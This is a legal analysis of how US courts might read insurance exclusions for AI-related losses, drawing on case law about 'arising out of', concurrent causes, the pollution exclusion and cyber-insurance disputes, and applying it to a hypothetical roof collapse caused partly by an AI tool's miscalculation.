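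But the test has a lower limit. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Insoft v. Hiscox Insurance Co., Inc.* (2026), a family sued a security firm over a school trip on which two bullies had shared a hotel room with their victim and attempted a sexual assault. The firm's policy excluded claims "based upon or arising out of" sexual misconduct. A trial judge dismissed the case against the insurer, reasoning that the sexual and non-sexual bullying were intertwined. The appeals court disagreed. The phrase requires causation, not just events that happen in the same place on the same night, and the non-sexual bullying might have come first, in which case the later assault did not cause it.

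Texas and New York use the but-for test. In the Texas case, a technician at a surgical centre stole an anaesthetic by drawing it from ampoules with a dirty syringe and replacing it with salt water. Patients who received the drug later tested positive for hepatitis C. They sued an association of anaesthetists for, among other things, failing to lock up the drugs. The association's general liability policy excluded injury "due to" professional services, and the insurer pointed out that nobody would have caught the disease without the doctors' injections.

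Chief Justice Phillips, in *Utica National Insurance Company of Texas v. American Indemnity Company* (2004), agreed that the injections were a but-for cause, but held that "due to" requires a more direct link. Other exclusions in the same policy, for pollution and cars, used "arising out of", which in Texas means but-for causation. He reasoned that an insurer that chose different words must have meant something different. The policyholder's side won because of the words "due to". ISO's AI exclusion uses the broader "arising out of", so the same reasoning would hurt the contractor.

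In the New York case, *Mount Vernon Fire Insurance v. Creative Housing Ltd.* (1996), the victim of an assault in an apartment building sued the owner for failing to keep the place safe. The owner's policy excluded claims "based on" assault. Judge Simons held that the exclusion applied because the victim would have had no claim but for the assault. The owner's negligence might well have been a proximate cause of her injuries, but that mattered only to the owner's liability and did not affect its insurance coverage.

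The engineer's approval of the beam resembles the owner's poor security. Failing to catch the AI tool's mistake is negligence, but the engineer would have had nothing to catch if the tool had not made it. A New York insurer would therefore treat the tool's error as the basis of the claim, even if the engineer should have noticed it.

The contractor could try to distinguish an earlier case on which Simons relied. A nightclub's guard had shot an off-duty police officer, and the court applied the exclusion because the officer could not establish negligent hiring without proving the assault. The visitors to the hall, by contrast, can prove that the beam was too small without mentioning software. Whether a New York court would accept this distinction is hard to say. The stronger reading of *Mount Vernon* is that it concerns what led to the injury, not which facts the plaintiff has to prove.

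Very ordinary connections can also satisfy a but-for test. Rivkin Radler's *New York Insurance Coverage Law Update* (2020) reports on a contractor's project manager who was walking to his car when he was injured by a grinder that an electrical subcontractor's employee was using. The subcontractor's policy excluded injuries to a contractor's employees that arose out of the contractor's work. The court applied the exclusion because the accident would not have happened but for that work.

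New Jersey has required a "substantial nexus" in some of its cases. In a 2009 case, a man slipped on an icy driveway and, as he fell, struck a jack that his host was using to repair a truck. The New Jersey Supreme Court had to decide whether the injury arose out of maintaining the truck. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Auto Coverage, Homeowners Coverage, and “Arising Out Of” Dispute* (2010), the court held that the ice was the cause and the jack was incidental. An AI tool that only formatted the drawings for the hall would be similarly incidental.

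In *Flomerfelt v. Cardiello* (2010), New Jersey's best-known decision on the phrase, a young woman's injuries had several possible causes. She overdosed at a house party, and tests found alcohol, marijuana, opiates and cocaine in her system. She sued the host, blaming the drugs, the alcohol and his delay in calling for help. His parents' insurer relied on an exclusion for claims "arising out of" illegal drugs. An intermediate court sided with the insurer because the experts linked the injuries at least partly to drugs.

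The state's Supreme Court reversed. Claims Journal's *New Jersey Supreme Court* (2010) reports that the court found "arising out of" ambiguous when used without further qualification. The court ordered the insurer to defend the host because alcohol or the delay might have caused the harm, but it did not decide who would pay a judgment. The missing bolts could likewise require an insurer to defend a claim over the hall, at least until engineers determine why the roof fell.

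Few courts read "arising out of" alone as requiring proximate cause. A Florida appeals court did so in 1997, according to Cantero, but later explained that the ambiguity in that case came from the phrase combined with other wording.

The ranking of the four tests is approximate. Florida's test is supposed to be the loosest, but the Florida Supreme Court once held that injuries from a fight between two drivers did not arise out of the collision that started it. Without the collision there would have been no fight, so the injuries would have met a literal but-for test.

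### The same words in a promise and in an exclusion

Insurers use "arising out of" both to grant coverage and to exclude it. Courts resolve doubt in the customer's favour, which suggests reading the phrase broadly in a grant and narrowly in an exclusion. California courts do this. New Jersey's Appellate Division explains that the state has the same general rule, but its courts have also read "arising out of" broadly in exclusions.

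Florida reads "arising out of" the same way in coverage clauses and exclusions, and New York probably does too. Simons held that "based on" and "arising out of" mean the same as each other in both kinds of clause. He also found neither phrase ambiguous, which leaves little reason to read them more narrowly in an exclusion. The broad reading has also helped policyholders in Florida. The Eleventh Circuit later treated *Taurus* as decisive for a clause that gave the retailer J.C. Penney coverage for injury "arising out of" a supplier's products.

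California's approach can give "arising out of" two meanings, even within one policy, which makes sense if the phrase is ambiguous. Florida's courts reach a different result because they consider the phrase clear.

Courts in a minority of states have found "arising out of" ambiguous. Cantero lists Indiana, Montana, Nevada and North Carolina as having done so by 2005, though only the Indiana and North Carolina cases concerned exclusions. The contractor would have a better chance of coverage in either of those two states than in Florida.

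Consistency does have the advantage of letting separate coverage begin exactly where an exclusion stops. Taurus, for example, could have bought optional coverage for its products that used the same definition as the exclusion. If an insurer sells separate AI coverage in the same way, Florida's approach should leave no gap between the two policies, whereas California's could make both pay.

### "In any way involving" and other linking phrases

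Some AI exclusions use wording that may not require a cause at all. The leading cases on such wording come from New Jersey.

In the first case, a Home Depot employee lost parts of her fingers in a machine for cutting window blinds. The company that supplied and maintained the machine had a CGL policy that excluded injury "in any way connected with" its operations in certain New York counties. An intermediate court found no causal relationship between the company's work at the store and the accident. Judge Fuentes, writing for the state Supreme Court in *Norman International, Inc. v. Admiral Insurance Company* (2022), held that the exclusion did not require one. The exclusion joined its linking phrases with "or", so any one of them was enough, and a "tangential" connection satisfied the broadest.

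The second case concerned a directors and officers policy from Berkley, the company behind the "absolute" AI exclusion. The policy excluded claims "in any way involving" an executive's wrongful acts in his role at some other company. The executive had allegedly used his control of several firms to divert money from one that Berkley did not insure. In *Mist Pharmaceuticals, LLC v. Berkley Insurance Company* (2026), Justice Patterson held that the exclusion applied even without a finding that his acts at the uninsured firm caused the harm. Two of the seven justices dissented because they thought the clause excluded only wrongs he committed in his uninsured role, or was at least ambiguous.

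Hamilton's AI exclusion and the unnamed insurer's use almost the same phrase, so *Mist* is the most important recent decision for their customers, but it may be narrower than it looks. The executive's role at the uninsured firm was "front and center" in every allegation, and the intermediate court had found that it was a but-for cause. In *Norman*, too, the employee would not have been cut if nobody had supplied the machine. Neither court had to apply its rule to an excluded activity that did not help cause the harm. If the contractor used a chatbot only to write the minutes of site meetings, a New Jersey court might still hold that the visitors' claim did not "involve" AI.

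The table ranks the phrases from broadest to narrowest. The order of "attributable to", "due to" and "caused by" is a judgement based on ordinary English and the Texas decision, because courts have not compared all three.

| Linking phrase | Link required | AI exclusions that use it |
|---|---|---|
| "in any way involving" | Any real connection, with no need for a cause (New Jersey) | Hamilton, unnamed insurer |
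| "related to" | No cause needed (New Jersey) | None of those discussed here |
| "arising out of" | Some causal connection (Florida) or but-for cause (Texas, New York) | ISO, Berkley, Hamilton, unnamed insurer |
| "based upon" | Same as "arising out of", if read like "based on" in New York | Berkley, Hamilton, unnamed insurer |
| "attributable to" | Unsettled, but probably a cause that explains the loss | Berkley |
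| "due to" | More direct than but-for cause (Texas) | None of those discussed here |
| "caused by" | A cause, usually in a stricter sense | None of those discussed here |

Insurers join these phrases with "or", so the exclusion is as broad as the broadest phrase. "Attributable to" therefore adds little to Berkley's form, which already includes "arising out of".

Berkley's AI exclusion also lacks "in any way involving", the phrase that decided *Mist*. If another exclusion in the same policy contains that phrase, a customer can use *Utica*'s reasoning to argue that the insurer knew how to exclude claims without a causal link and chose not to for AI. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* advises customers to negotiate both "arising out of" and "in any way involving" out of AI exclusions. A customer in New Jersey who can remove only one should remove "in any way involving".

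### When an excluded cause and a covered cause combine

A court can use the tests above to decide whether AI is linked closely enough to the harm. They do not fully settle whether the insurer must pay when the harm also has a cause that the policy covers.

The classic case is *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973). As the California Supreme Court described the facts, Wayne Partridge had filed down the trigger mechanism of his pistol so that it would fire at a light touch. One night he and two friends were shooting at jackrabbits from the windows of his moving Ford Bronco. He drove off the road after a rabbit and hit a bump, and the pistol went off and paralysed one of the friends.

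Partridge had car insurance and homeowner's insurance, both from State Farm. The homeowner's policy excluded injury "arising out of" the use of a motor vehicle. Partridge had negligently filed the trigger of his gun and then driven negligently, and the gun went off in the car. The court held that both policies covered the injury, because his work on the trigger had nothing to do with the car and the gun could have gone off anywhere. In California, a liability insurer has to pay if a covered risk and an excluded risk are both proximate causes of an injury and the covered risk exists independently of the excluded one.

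Justice Clark, dissenting in *Partridge*, thought the exclusion clearly applied to these facts and that the court should have enforced it. His objection has some force, since a shooting in a car bouncing across rough ground does seem to arise out of using the car. The majority replied that the homeowner had also paid for coverage of careless acts with guns and should not lose it because a car was involved.

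For the contractor, the missing bolts are like the filed trigger. Leaving them out would have been careless even if a human had sized the beam, or if the beam had been the right size. The engineer's approval, by contrast, was negligent only because the AI tool made a mistake. So the contractor's best argument in California is that the installer was careless. Showing only that a human was involved would probably not be enough.

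Texas treats combined causes in the opposite way. Under *Utica*, the insurer must pay if a covered event and an excluded event each independently caused the injury. If the two combined to cause it and nobody can separate them, the exclusion applies. Partridge's rough driving and his gun's hair trigger seem to have combined to cause the injury, so a Texas court might well have decided his case for the insurer.

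In *Garvey v. State Farm* (1989), the California Supreme Court said lower courts had misapplied *Partridge* to claims for damage to the policyholder's own property, where a different rule applies. But the court has kept the *Partridge* rule for liability insurance and has since applied it to a dispute over pollution.

Insurers can word exclusions to avoid the result in *Partridge*. Many property policies exclude certain losses "regardless of any other cause or event" that contributes to them, at the same time or in any order. Liability insurers sometimes use shorter wording. In a footnote in *Insoft*, the court mentioned a second insurer whose policy excluded suits that arose "in whole or in part" from sexual misconduct, and it thought "in part" was enough to exclude all of the family's claims.

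ISO's AI exclusion contains no such words, although ISO has used them elsewhere in the CGL line. Its exclusion for mould and bacteria, CG 21 67, excludes injury that would not have happened "in whole or in part" but for the mould, regardless of what else contributed. The contractor can argue that ISO would have copied that language if it had wanted to exclude every loss that AI only partly caused. This argument should help in California, but it may fail in Florida or New York, where "arising out of" is already broad.

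### Who pays for the beam

The answer depends on why the roof fell, and the facts so far allow three explanations. Both mistakes may have been needed, in which case either a bigger beam or a full set of bolts would have held the roof up. Either mistake may have been enough by itself. Or only the missing bolts may have mattered, because the beam, though undersized, was strong enough for that day's load.

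The table shows who would probably bear the $4 million in each case. In the first row, the policy uses "in any way involving" instead of ISO's wording.

| Rule | Both mistakes needed | Either was enough | Only the bolts mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cause needed ("in any way involving") | Contractor | Contractor | Probably the contractor |
| Some causal connection | Contractor | Probably the contractor | Insurer |
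| But-for cause | Contractor | Insurer, if read literally | Insurer |
| Substantial connection | Probably the contractor | Unclear | Insurer |
| Proximate cause | Probably the contractor | Unclear | Insurer |
| *Partridge* | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |

If both mistakes were needed to cause the collapse, the choice among the four tests hardly matters. A roof collapse is a foreseeable result of an undersized beam, and the engineer's failure to catch the error probably does not break the chain of causation. The AI tool's mistake is then a proximate cause as well as a but-for cause, and the contractor loses unless the court follows *Partridge* or a similar rule. So the rule on combined causes may matter more to this contractor than the meaning of "arising out of".

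If either mistake alone was enough, the roof would have fallen even if the AI tool had been right, so the tool was not a but-for cause and the insurer pays. The Texas rule on independent causes leads to the same result. But judges usually relax the but-for test when deciding who is liable for an accident with two sufficient causes, since otherwise both wrongdoers could escape liability. The insurer would ask the court to relax the test when applying the exclusion too.

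The strictness of the test matters most when AI played a minor role. Suppose the AI tool sized the beam correctly, but an AI scheduling assistant had assigned a careless installer to the job. The bolts would have been in place without the assistant, so the loss meets a literal but-for test. The insurer would almost certainly have to pay under a proximate cause test, and probably under a substantial connection test as well.

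The same rules could affect a firm that never used AI. If the installer had been a subcontractor with its own CGL policy containing CG 40 47, its insurer could argue that the collapse arose out of the contractor's AI tool. *Mount Vernon* gives this argument some support, because the court held that it did not matter whether the owner, an employee or a stranger committed the assault. However, the exclusion in that policy expressly applied "whether or not committed by or at the direction of the insured", and ISO's AI form has no equivalent wording. The subcontractor could still lose $4 million of coverage because of a calculation it never saw, even if its only mistake was forgetting some bolts.

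### If the complaint never mentions AI

The visitors' lawyers may know nothing about the AI tool. They may prefer not to know, because an insured defendant is more likely to be able to pay. Suppose their complaint alleges only that the beam was too small and that bolts were missing.

Florida and Texas courts compare only the complaint and the policy, so the insurer there would have to defend the suit. In Florida, it must defend the whole suit if any of the allegations fall within the coverage.

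New Jersey makes an exception that could apply to many AI claims. Fuentes took it from an older case, which gives this example. Suppose a policy covers the customer's Ford but not his Chevrolet, and an injured person's complaint says the Ford hit him when it was the Chevrolet. The trial will decide whether the customer drove carelessly, which does not depend on which car he drove. Since the trial will not settle the fact that determines coverage, the insurer may look beyond the complaint and refuse to defend.

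Whether a person or a program sized the beam is a fact of this kind. The visitors need to show that the beam was unsafe and the contractor careless, and they can do both without establishing who or what calculated its size. A New Jersey insurer could therefore ask for the engineer's records and use them to refuse a defence. The policyholder lawyers Jesse and Fiur, in *NJ High Court Ruling Doesn't Negate Insurer Duty To Defend* (2022), call this a narrow exception for a clearly defined issue that the underlying case cannot resolve. But the origin of a calculation seems to fit even that description.

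A complaint that doesn't mention AI gives the contractor much less protection against having to pay the judgment itself. The insurer can defend the suit and later try to prove, in a separate case, that the loss arose out of AI. In *Utica*, the insurer had to pay its share of the defence costs, but the court sent the dispute over the roughly $1 million settlement back for a trial on what had caused the infections.

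The defence may then create a conflict of interest. Fuentes notes that an insurer has little reason to fight hard on a point if losing it would put the claim within an exclusion. In the suit over the hall, the contractor would want the evidence to show that the bolts alone brought the roof down, but its insurer, which is paying for the lawyers, would benefit if the evidence implicated the beam.

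## Will courts enforce an exclusion this broad as written?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have interpreted an AI exclusion. In April, ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* (2026) noted that courts had yet to fully address how the exclusions would apply, and in December Lyons described the coverage fights as still to come. ISO's forms took effect only in January 2026, and a coverage dispute often takes years to reach a state's highest court. For example, Illinois's leading decision on the pollution exclusion came in 1997, over a furnace leak that happened in 1990.

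The pollution exclusion is the closest tested precedent. Insurers wrote it in response to a new kind of liability, defined its key term very broadly, and used "arising out of" as the linking phrase. Judges split on whether it applied to accidents that few people would call pollution.

### How the pollution exclusion became "absolute"

Insurers added the first standard pollution exclusion to the CGL policy in 1970, when Congress was strengthening the Clean Air Act. The exclusion made an exception for "sudden and accidental" releases, the words at issue in *Aydin*. After years of litigation over "sudden", insurers introduced a new version in 1985, now usually called the absolute pollution exclusion. They removed both the exception and the requirement that the pollutant enter land, water or the atmosphere.

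The 1985 version excludes injury arising out of the "discharge, dispersal, release or escape" of pollutants. It defines a pollutant as "any solid, liquid, gaseous or thermal irritant or contaminant", including smoke, fumes and chemicals. Almost any substance will irritate something under the right conditions. In 1992 a federal appeals court noted that, read literally, the exclusion would apply when a person slips on spilled Drano drain cleaner or a swimmer has an allergic reaction to the chlorine in a public pool. Other judges have repeated these two examples ever since.

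### Illinois and California confine it

In *American States Insurance Co. v. Koloms* (1997), a furnace in a commercial building leaked carbon monoxide, and six people who worked there sued the owners for maintaining the furnace badly. The insurer argued that the policy's pollution exclusion applied because carbon monoxide is a toxic gas that federal regulations list as an air pollutant. The Illinois Supreme Court agreed that the exclusion's wording was specific, but found it ambiguous when applied to accidents that had nothing to do with pollution in the ordinary sense. The court confined the exclusion to "traditional environmental pollution", so the insurer had to defend the owners.

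The court relied heavily on the exclusion's history. Insurers had written it to avoid the cost of environmental litigation, especially government-ordered clean-ups. American States argued that the 1985 drafters had dropped the reference to land, water and air to broaden the exclusion. The court thought the deleted words were redundant, because "discharge", "dispersal", "release" and "escape" were already terms of environmental law.

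In *MacKinnon v. Truck Ins. Exch.* (2003), a landlord had hired a pest control firm to kill wasps at his apartment building. A tenant died, and her parents blamed the pesticide. The insurer defended the landlord for about eight months and then withdrew, and he settled the suit for $10,000. All seven justices of the California Supreme Court held that the exclusion did not apply.

The justices criticised other courts for taking the meaning of the exclusion from dictionaries, and asked instead how an ordinary reader would understand it. They searched a news database for sentences that used "discharge" as a verb along with "pesticide". Of 246 results, only two described the normal spraying of pesticide, and both came from discussions of insurance or law. The justices concluded that a reasonable reader could take the exclusion to mean what people commonly think of as pollution. The landlord therefore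 won, because an insurer in California must show that its reading is the only reasonable one.

### Texas and Florida apply it literally

In *National Union Fire Insurance Co. v. CBI Industries* (1995), an accident at a refinery sent a cloud of hydrofluoric acid over a city. The policyholder wanted to use evidence from outside the policy to prove that the parties had never intended to exclude accidental releases. The Texas Supreme Court found the wording clear and refused to consider the evidence, as the Fifth Circuit explained in *Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's London v. C.A. Turner Construction Company* (1997).

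Almost anyone would call an acid cloud over a city pollution, so *CBI* might well have come out the same way in Illinois. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had a harder case under Texas law, in which phenol gas filled a plastic rain tent and injured a pipe-fitter who was welding inside. The court held that the exclusion applied because its text did not distinguish environmental harm from a workplace accident. But the judges agreed that the exclusion should not apply to someone who slips on Drano, and they distinguished that example from the pipe-fitter's case by the size of the gas release.

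Insurers have tried to take the literal reading further. *National Union Fire Insurance Co. of Pittsburgh v. CBI Industries, Inc.*, a page in a free online casebook on H2O, describes an insurer that faced a potential $25 million liability after a 2007 office fire in Houston and argued that the smoke that killed three people was pollution.

In *Deni Associates of Florida, Inc. v. State Farm* (1998), the Florida Supreme Court decided two cases together. In one, an architectural engineering firm was moving equipment when ammonia spilled from a blueprint machine. People who breathed the fumes sued the firm, and neighbouring tenants claimed for income lost during the evacuation. In the other, a helicopter spraying a citrus grove splashed insecticide on two men on the adjacent property.

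The court applied the exclusion to both accidents. It refused to consider the drafting history because it found the words clear. It also declined to adopt the doctrine of reasonable expectations, under which a court protects the coverage a sensible customer would expect. Even Florida's insurance department, which supported the policyholders, opposed the doctrine because it expected it to increase litigation. Two of the seven justices would have held that the policy covered the ammonia spill, because otherwise the exclusion would "swallow the coverage".

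The majority added that it would not read a policy to reach "an absurd result", but did not explain what would count as absurd. The California Supreme Court later called this combination "a recipe for judicial confusion", which seems fair. Florida's literal reading still has limits in practice. Florida Realtors' *Insurer Denied in Blood ‘Pollutant’ Dispute* (2023) reports that the state's Supreme Court declined to hear an insurer's appeal over the cost of cleaning up blood after a burglary. The insurer had argued that blood was a pollutant. The refusal left the ruling against the insurer in place but set no precedent.

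The Florida and California courts also disagreed about which reading was more common. In 1998 the Florida Supreme Court considered decisions from all levels of court and found that a substantial majority favoured insurers, who had cited more than 100 cases from 36 other states. In 2003 the California Supreme Court considered only state supreme court decisions and listed ten for the narrow reading and five for the broad one, with Pennsylvania on both lists. The California count is the better guide for a policyholder, because a state's highest court has the final word on that state's insurance law.

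Courts that read the exclusion narrowly still enforce it against ordinary pollution. In the Illinois Supreme Court case *Griffith Foods International, Inc. v. National Union Fire Insurance Company* (2026), neighbours of a plant that sterilised medical equipment alleged that it had emitted ethylene oxide for more than 35 years and had given some of them cancer. The companies argued that the emissions were not pollution because the state had permitted them. The court held that the permit was irrelevant, since the exclusion contained no exception for authorised emissions and the companies would not have needed a permit for something harmless. In Bloomberg Government's *Insurers Score Decisive Win in Illinois on Pollution Exclusion*, the policyholder lawyer Robert Horkovich objected that insurers had originally meant to exclude only intentional pollution.

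A business that argues a regulator approved its AI system will probably get a similar answer, because neither ISO's form nor Berkley's makes an exception for approved systems.

### Does "artificial intelligence" have a core meaning?

To narrow an AI exclusion as courts in Illinois and California narrowed the pollution exclusion, a court would need a more limited, familiar meaning to apply. It could look for one in the kind of system or accident involved.

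Narrowing by the kind of system would matter most under Berkley's "absolute" exclusion. Its definition covers any machine-based system that "infers" how to generate outputs, which is nearly as open-ended as "irritant or contaminant". A court could do what the California justices did with "pollutant" and ask what people commonly think of as AI. Most people would probably include a chatbot and a self-driving car but leave out a spam filter. National Law Review gives this approach some support by pointing out that few of the brokers who sell policies, the risk managers who buy them and the judges who interpret them are engineers.

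The insurer could object that the common meaning of "AI" keeps changing. Software companies now use the label for products that nobody called AI a few years ago, so a court relying on common usage could interpret two identically worded policies differently. The insurer could also argue that Berkley supplied a definition to avoid this problem, but the pollution exclusion had a definition too, and the California court set its literal meaning aside because it was too broad to be useful.

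Under ISO's form, a common-usage test would do little to help the contractor whose hall collapsed. If the tool that sized the beam was a chatbot, it was generative AI under any definition. The contractor would have to argue from the kind of accident instead, and could cite *Koloms*. Carbon monoxide was plainly a pollutant by federal standards in that case, but the owners kept their coverage because a leaking furnace is a routine hazard of running a building. An undersized beam is likewise a routine hazard of construction, whether a person or a program did the calculation.

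The insurer has good grounds for distinguishing this exclusion from the pollution exclusion. "Pollution" describes a kind of event that people recognized before insurers excluded it, whereas "generative artificial intelligence" describes a tool with no comparable set of traditional accidents. The Illinois and California courts also relied on the words "discharge, dispersal, release or escape", which suggested environmental harm. CG 40 47 connects the injury to the AI only with the words "arising out of", so the contractor has less text to support a narrow reading.

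A Maryland appeals court doubted that insurers had meant to exclude only industrial pollution, since they had attached the pollution exclusion to homeowners' policies. The Illinois Supreme Court did not follow that decision, but the Maryland court's reasoning may be more persuasive for AI. If an insurer attaches CG 40 47 to a florist's policy, it presumably means to exclude the florist's everyday uses of AI, because a florist is unlikely to have any others.

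The contractor could argue that the exclusion's purpose limits its scope. If insurers wrote it because one AI mistake can lead to thousands of claims, as in the production-line example from Lyons, a single roof collapse is not the kind of loss they feared. This argument might interest a court that looks at drafting history, but CG 40 47 does not mention the number of victims. *Griffith* suggests that even the Illinois court would hesitate to add such a limit.

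Insurers' own statements could help policyholders more. Beveridge & Diamond's *Beware of “Absolutes”* (2018) cites testimony and industry documents from when regulators approved the absolute pollution exclusion. According to the law firm, this evidence shows that the exclusion was neither "total" nor "absolute" and that policies containing it still covered some liability for products and completed work. Policyholders' lawyers will presumably look for similar statements in the AI filings. In Florida, however, they would first have to persuade a court that the AI exclusion is ambiguous.

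On balance, the insurer has the stronger case when a generative tool's mistake injures someone, and the policyholder does when AI is involved but its output has nothing to do with the danger. The closest equivalent to the Drano example may be a customer who slips on a leaflet written by a chatbot. Even a Florida court seems very unlikely to apply the exclusion to that fall.

### A recent reading in context

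A court can also narrow an exclusion by looking at the words around the disputed term. Mount Vernon Fire, the insurer that won the New York assault case, lost on this ground in Massachusetts on February 10, 2026. Nossaman's *Judge Applies Well-Established Rules of Policy Interpretation* (2026) describes the dispute, in which an estate agency faced a copyright claim for using an architect's drawings to advertise a house. The agency's E&O policy excluded "disputes involving" the theft, embezzlement or improper use of "funds, account information or other property". Mount Vernon argued that the drawings were property and that the agency had used them improperly.

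Judge Saylor held that the insurer had to defend the agency. The other words in the exclusion suggested deliberate financial wrongdoing. And if "property" included everything a person can own, the exclusion would not have needed to list funds and account information. The judge also considered why an estate agent buys this insurance. Agents produce a lot of marketing material, so using someone else's drawing by mistake is an ordinary risk of the business.

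"Disputes involving" is a very broad linking phrase, but it did not help the insurer because the judge read the subject of the exclusion narrowly. Reading ISO's exclusion the same way could help the timber merchant argue that a regression model's estimates fall outside its list of text, images, audio, video and code. This argument would be weaker for a chatbot, whose output is on the list. The Massachusetts ruling came from a trial court, so other judges can disagree with it.

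### If nearly every activity involves AI

Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an exclusion that would leave the customer with insurance in name only, which lawyers call illusory coverage. Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight* notes that software companies have built AI into tools for customer service, fraud monitoring and contract review, and into Microsoft Office. A broad exclusion may therefore give the insurer an argument for denying a claim whenever AI was in the background. Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, gives the example of an email program that suggests a reply containing a crucial typo. The person who failed to proofread the reply would normally be at fault, but an overbroad exclusion could still remove coverage for the loss.

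The insurer would answer that the exclusion reduces coverage without making it illusory. A CGL policy with CG 40 47 attached still covers claims by a customer who slips on a wet floor or a passer-by hit by a falling ladder. This answer is probably sufficient for most businesses in 2026.

That argument is less convincing for a business that sells AI. If an insurer put Berkley's wording into a software company's E&O policy, the exclusion would apply to any product or service "incorporating" AI, which might be everything the company sells. The company could follow Judge Saylor's reasoning and argue that the exclusion leaves little or nothing of the coverage it paid for.

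The illusory coverage argument should also grow stronger as more businesses adopt AI, even if the wording stays the same. Suppose an AI scheduling tool fails to send a cleaner, and a customer slips on the wet floor. In a state where courts read "arising out of" broadly, the insurer could use the exclusion to dispute even this ordinary claim.

Insurers can also reply that customers can buy separate cover. In *Griffith*, the Illinois Supreme Court noted that insurers sell policies specifically for pollution, though it declined to speculate about whether any particular company could get one. This reply is currently weaker for AI. National Law Review mentions AI insurance from Munich Re and Armilla, a start-up working with Lloyd's, but in August 2026 Rosanes reported that no product in the admitted market replaced the coverage that the generative AI exclusions removed. A small contractor might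 have to buy cover in the non-admitted market or do without it.

Price may matter too, at least in California. The California Supreme Court observed that insurers had produced no evidence of telling buyers or regulators how much coverage their reading of the pollution exclusion would remove, or of cutting premiums to match. An insurer that clearly warned the contractor about CG 40 47 and gave a discount for it would be in a better position to enforce it.

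### Complaints that mix AI with other causes

Even if a court enforces the exclusion as written, the insurer may still have to defend a suit that combines AI-related allegations with others, as ProgramBusiness points out. Suppose visitors to the hall allege that the beam was too small and that a locked fire exit trapped some of them after the collapse. Locking the exit was careless regardless of the tool the contractor used to design the roof, and some visitors may have been hurt only because they could not get out.

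The insurer would reply that a plaintiff cannot create coverage by describing one accident in several ways. The court in *Griffith* said the only question was whether the suits rested on a claim that the emissions had caused the injuries. The insurer could likewise argue that every injury in the hall began with the AI tool's beam. Malone and O'Neill (2026), in *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*, worry that courts are becoming more receptive to insurers on the duty to defend, after a Delaware judge freed Meta's insurers from defending thousands of suits over allegedly addictive platforms. The allegation about the locked exit helps the contractor more than "negligent supervision of the design" does, because it describes a separate danger.

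Winning a defence would still leave open who pays a judgment, as it did for the owners in *Koloms*.

### What a missing exclusion implies

Some businesses will have a policy with no AI exclusion. They can argue, as Crawford also does, that the new exclusions imply coverage where they are missing. This argument is strongest for policies sold since January 2026, because an insurer that sold one without ISO's optional endorsements had a ready-made exclusion and did not use it. An insurer that sold a policy in 2023 can say that no such form existed and that it had not thought about the question.

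The pollution cases give some support to the insurers' reply that an endorsement may only clarify the older wording. In *Koloms*, the insurer argued that its industry had changed the wording in 1985 to change the meaning, and the court disagreed. If courts are reluctant to infer much when insurers delete words from an exclusion, they may be equally reluctant when insurers add a new exclusion.

But a policyholder whose policy is silent on AI doesn't really need the inference, because the insurer has to find another reason not to pay. Shumaker warns that insurers may argue the injury was not an "occurrence" because the business deployed the AI intentionally.

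The inference that ordinary policies cover AI losses could even hurt a business whose policy has the exclusion. If ordinary policies cover those losses, the exclusion must remove something substantial, and a court will be less willing to read it so narrowly that it removes very little. A company that gets the exclusion at renewal could face this problem if an AI tool's mistake injures people both before and after the renewal date. It would want to argue that the old policy covered AI losses and that the new exclusion removes hardly any of them, but the first argument could weaken the second.

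## What happened when insurers rewrote their policies for cyber risk?

Insurers have rewritten their policies for a new technology before. Between about 2011 and 2023, courts and regulators worked out which ordinary policies covered hacking and computer failures, while insurers moved much of that cover into separate policies. Most of the disputes were about a few words, and several of the arguments could come up again in cases about AI.

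### Who published the stolen data?

In April 2011 hackers broke into Sony's PlayStation online services. About 60 lawsuits followed, according to Cozen O'Connor's *PlayStation Problems* (2014), and Sony asked its general liability insurer, Zurich, to defend it against them. The theft of passwords is not a bodily injury, so Sony relied on its policy's coverage for personal and advertising injury, which included "oral or written publication in any manner" of material that violates someone's privacy.

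The clause did not specify who had to do the publishing. In February 2014 Justice Jeffrey Oing, a New York trial judge, held that it had to be the policyholder. Hackers had taken the data, and he said the clause "cannot be expanded to include third-party acts" (Insurance Journal, 2014). Sony appealed, but the two companies settled before the appeals court ruled (Insurance Journal, 2015).

Sony lost because the policy's grant of coverage did not include what the hackers did. A company whose chatbot reveals a customer's medical history to a stranger would have a better claim, because the company runs the chatbot and no intruder is involved. An insurer that wants to avoid such claims therefore needs an exclusion more than Zurich did, and ISO's narrower AI form, CG 40 48, would work.

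### Excluding data

In 2013 ISO offered insurers an optional endorsement that deleted the privacy offence, and in May 2014 it introduced three exclusions for the disclosure of confidential information. Two applied to the whole policy, though one of these kept some cover for bodily injury. The third applied only to personal and advertising injury. By mid-June insurers could use the exclusions in 53 of 54 US jurisdictions.

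Ron Beiderman of ISO told Insurance Journal (2014) that the original forms were not necessarily written with hacking in mind. He denied that ISO had been slow, saying it tried to wait until an issue was "more fully developed" so that it could tailor its response.

The most important court decision concerned a different exclusion that was already in insurers' policies. In 2014 hackers stole the payment card details of tens of millions of Home Depot customers. Banks sued Home Depot for the cost of replacing cards and for income they lost when customers used their cards less. Home Depot settled for about $170 million. Its cyber insurers paid their full limit of $100 million, and Home Depot asked two general liability insurers, whose policies provided another $50 million, to contribute.

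Those policies covered the "loss of use" of tangible property, and a plastic card is tangible. But they also excluded damages arising from the loss of use of electronic data. Judge Thapar held in the Sixth Circuit's *Home Depot, Inc. v. Steadfast Insurance Company* (2025) that this exclusion barred the claim even if the banks' customers had lost the use of their cards.

Home Depot argued that nobody had lost the use of any data, because the thieves had copied it and more people could use it than before. Thapar replied that when a hacker learns someone's bank password, the password still opens the account but no longer protects it, and no ordinary person would call it as good as before. Under Georgia law, "arising out of" means but-for causation, and the banks would not have replaced the cards if hackers had not taken the data.

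Judge Murphy agreed with the result but doubted this step. Customers had presumably kept using their cards normally until Home Depot announced the theft. He thought the data and the cards had either both lost their use at that point or both kept it, and Home Depot lost the case either way. The banks later cancelled the cards because they had changed the data. His doubt is reasonable, and it suggests how far the court stretched "loss of use" while calling the words unambiguous.

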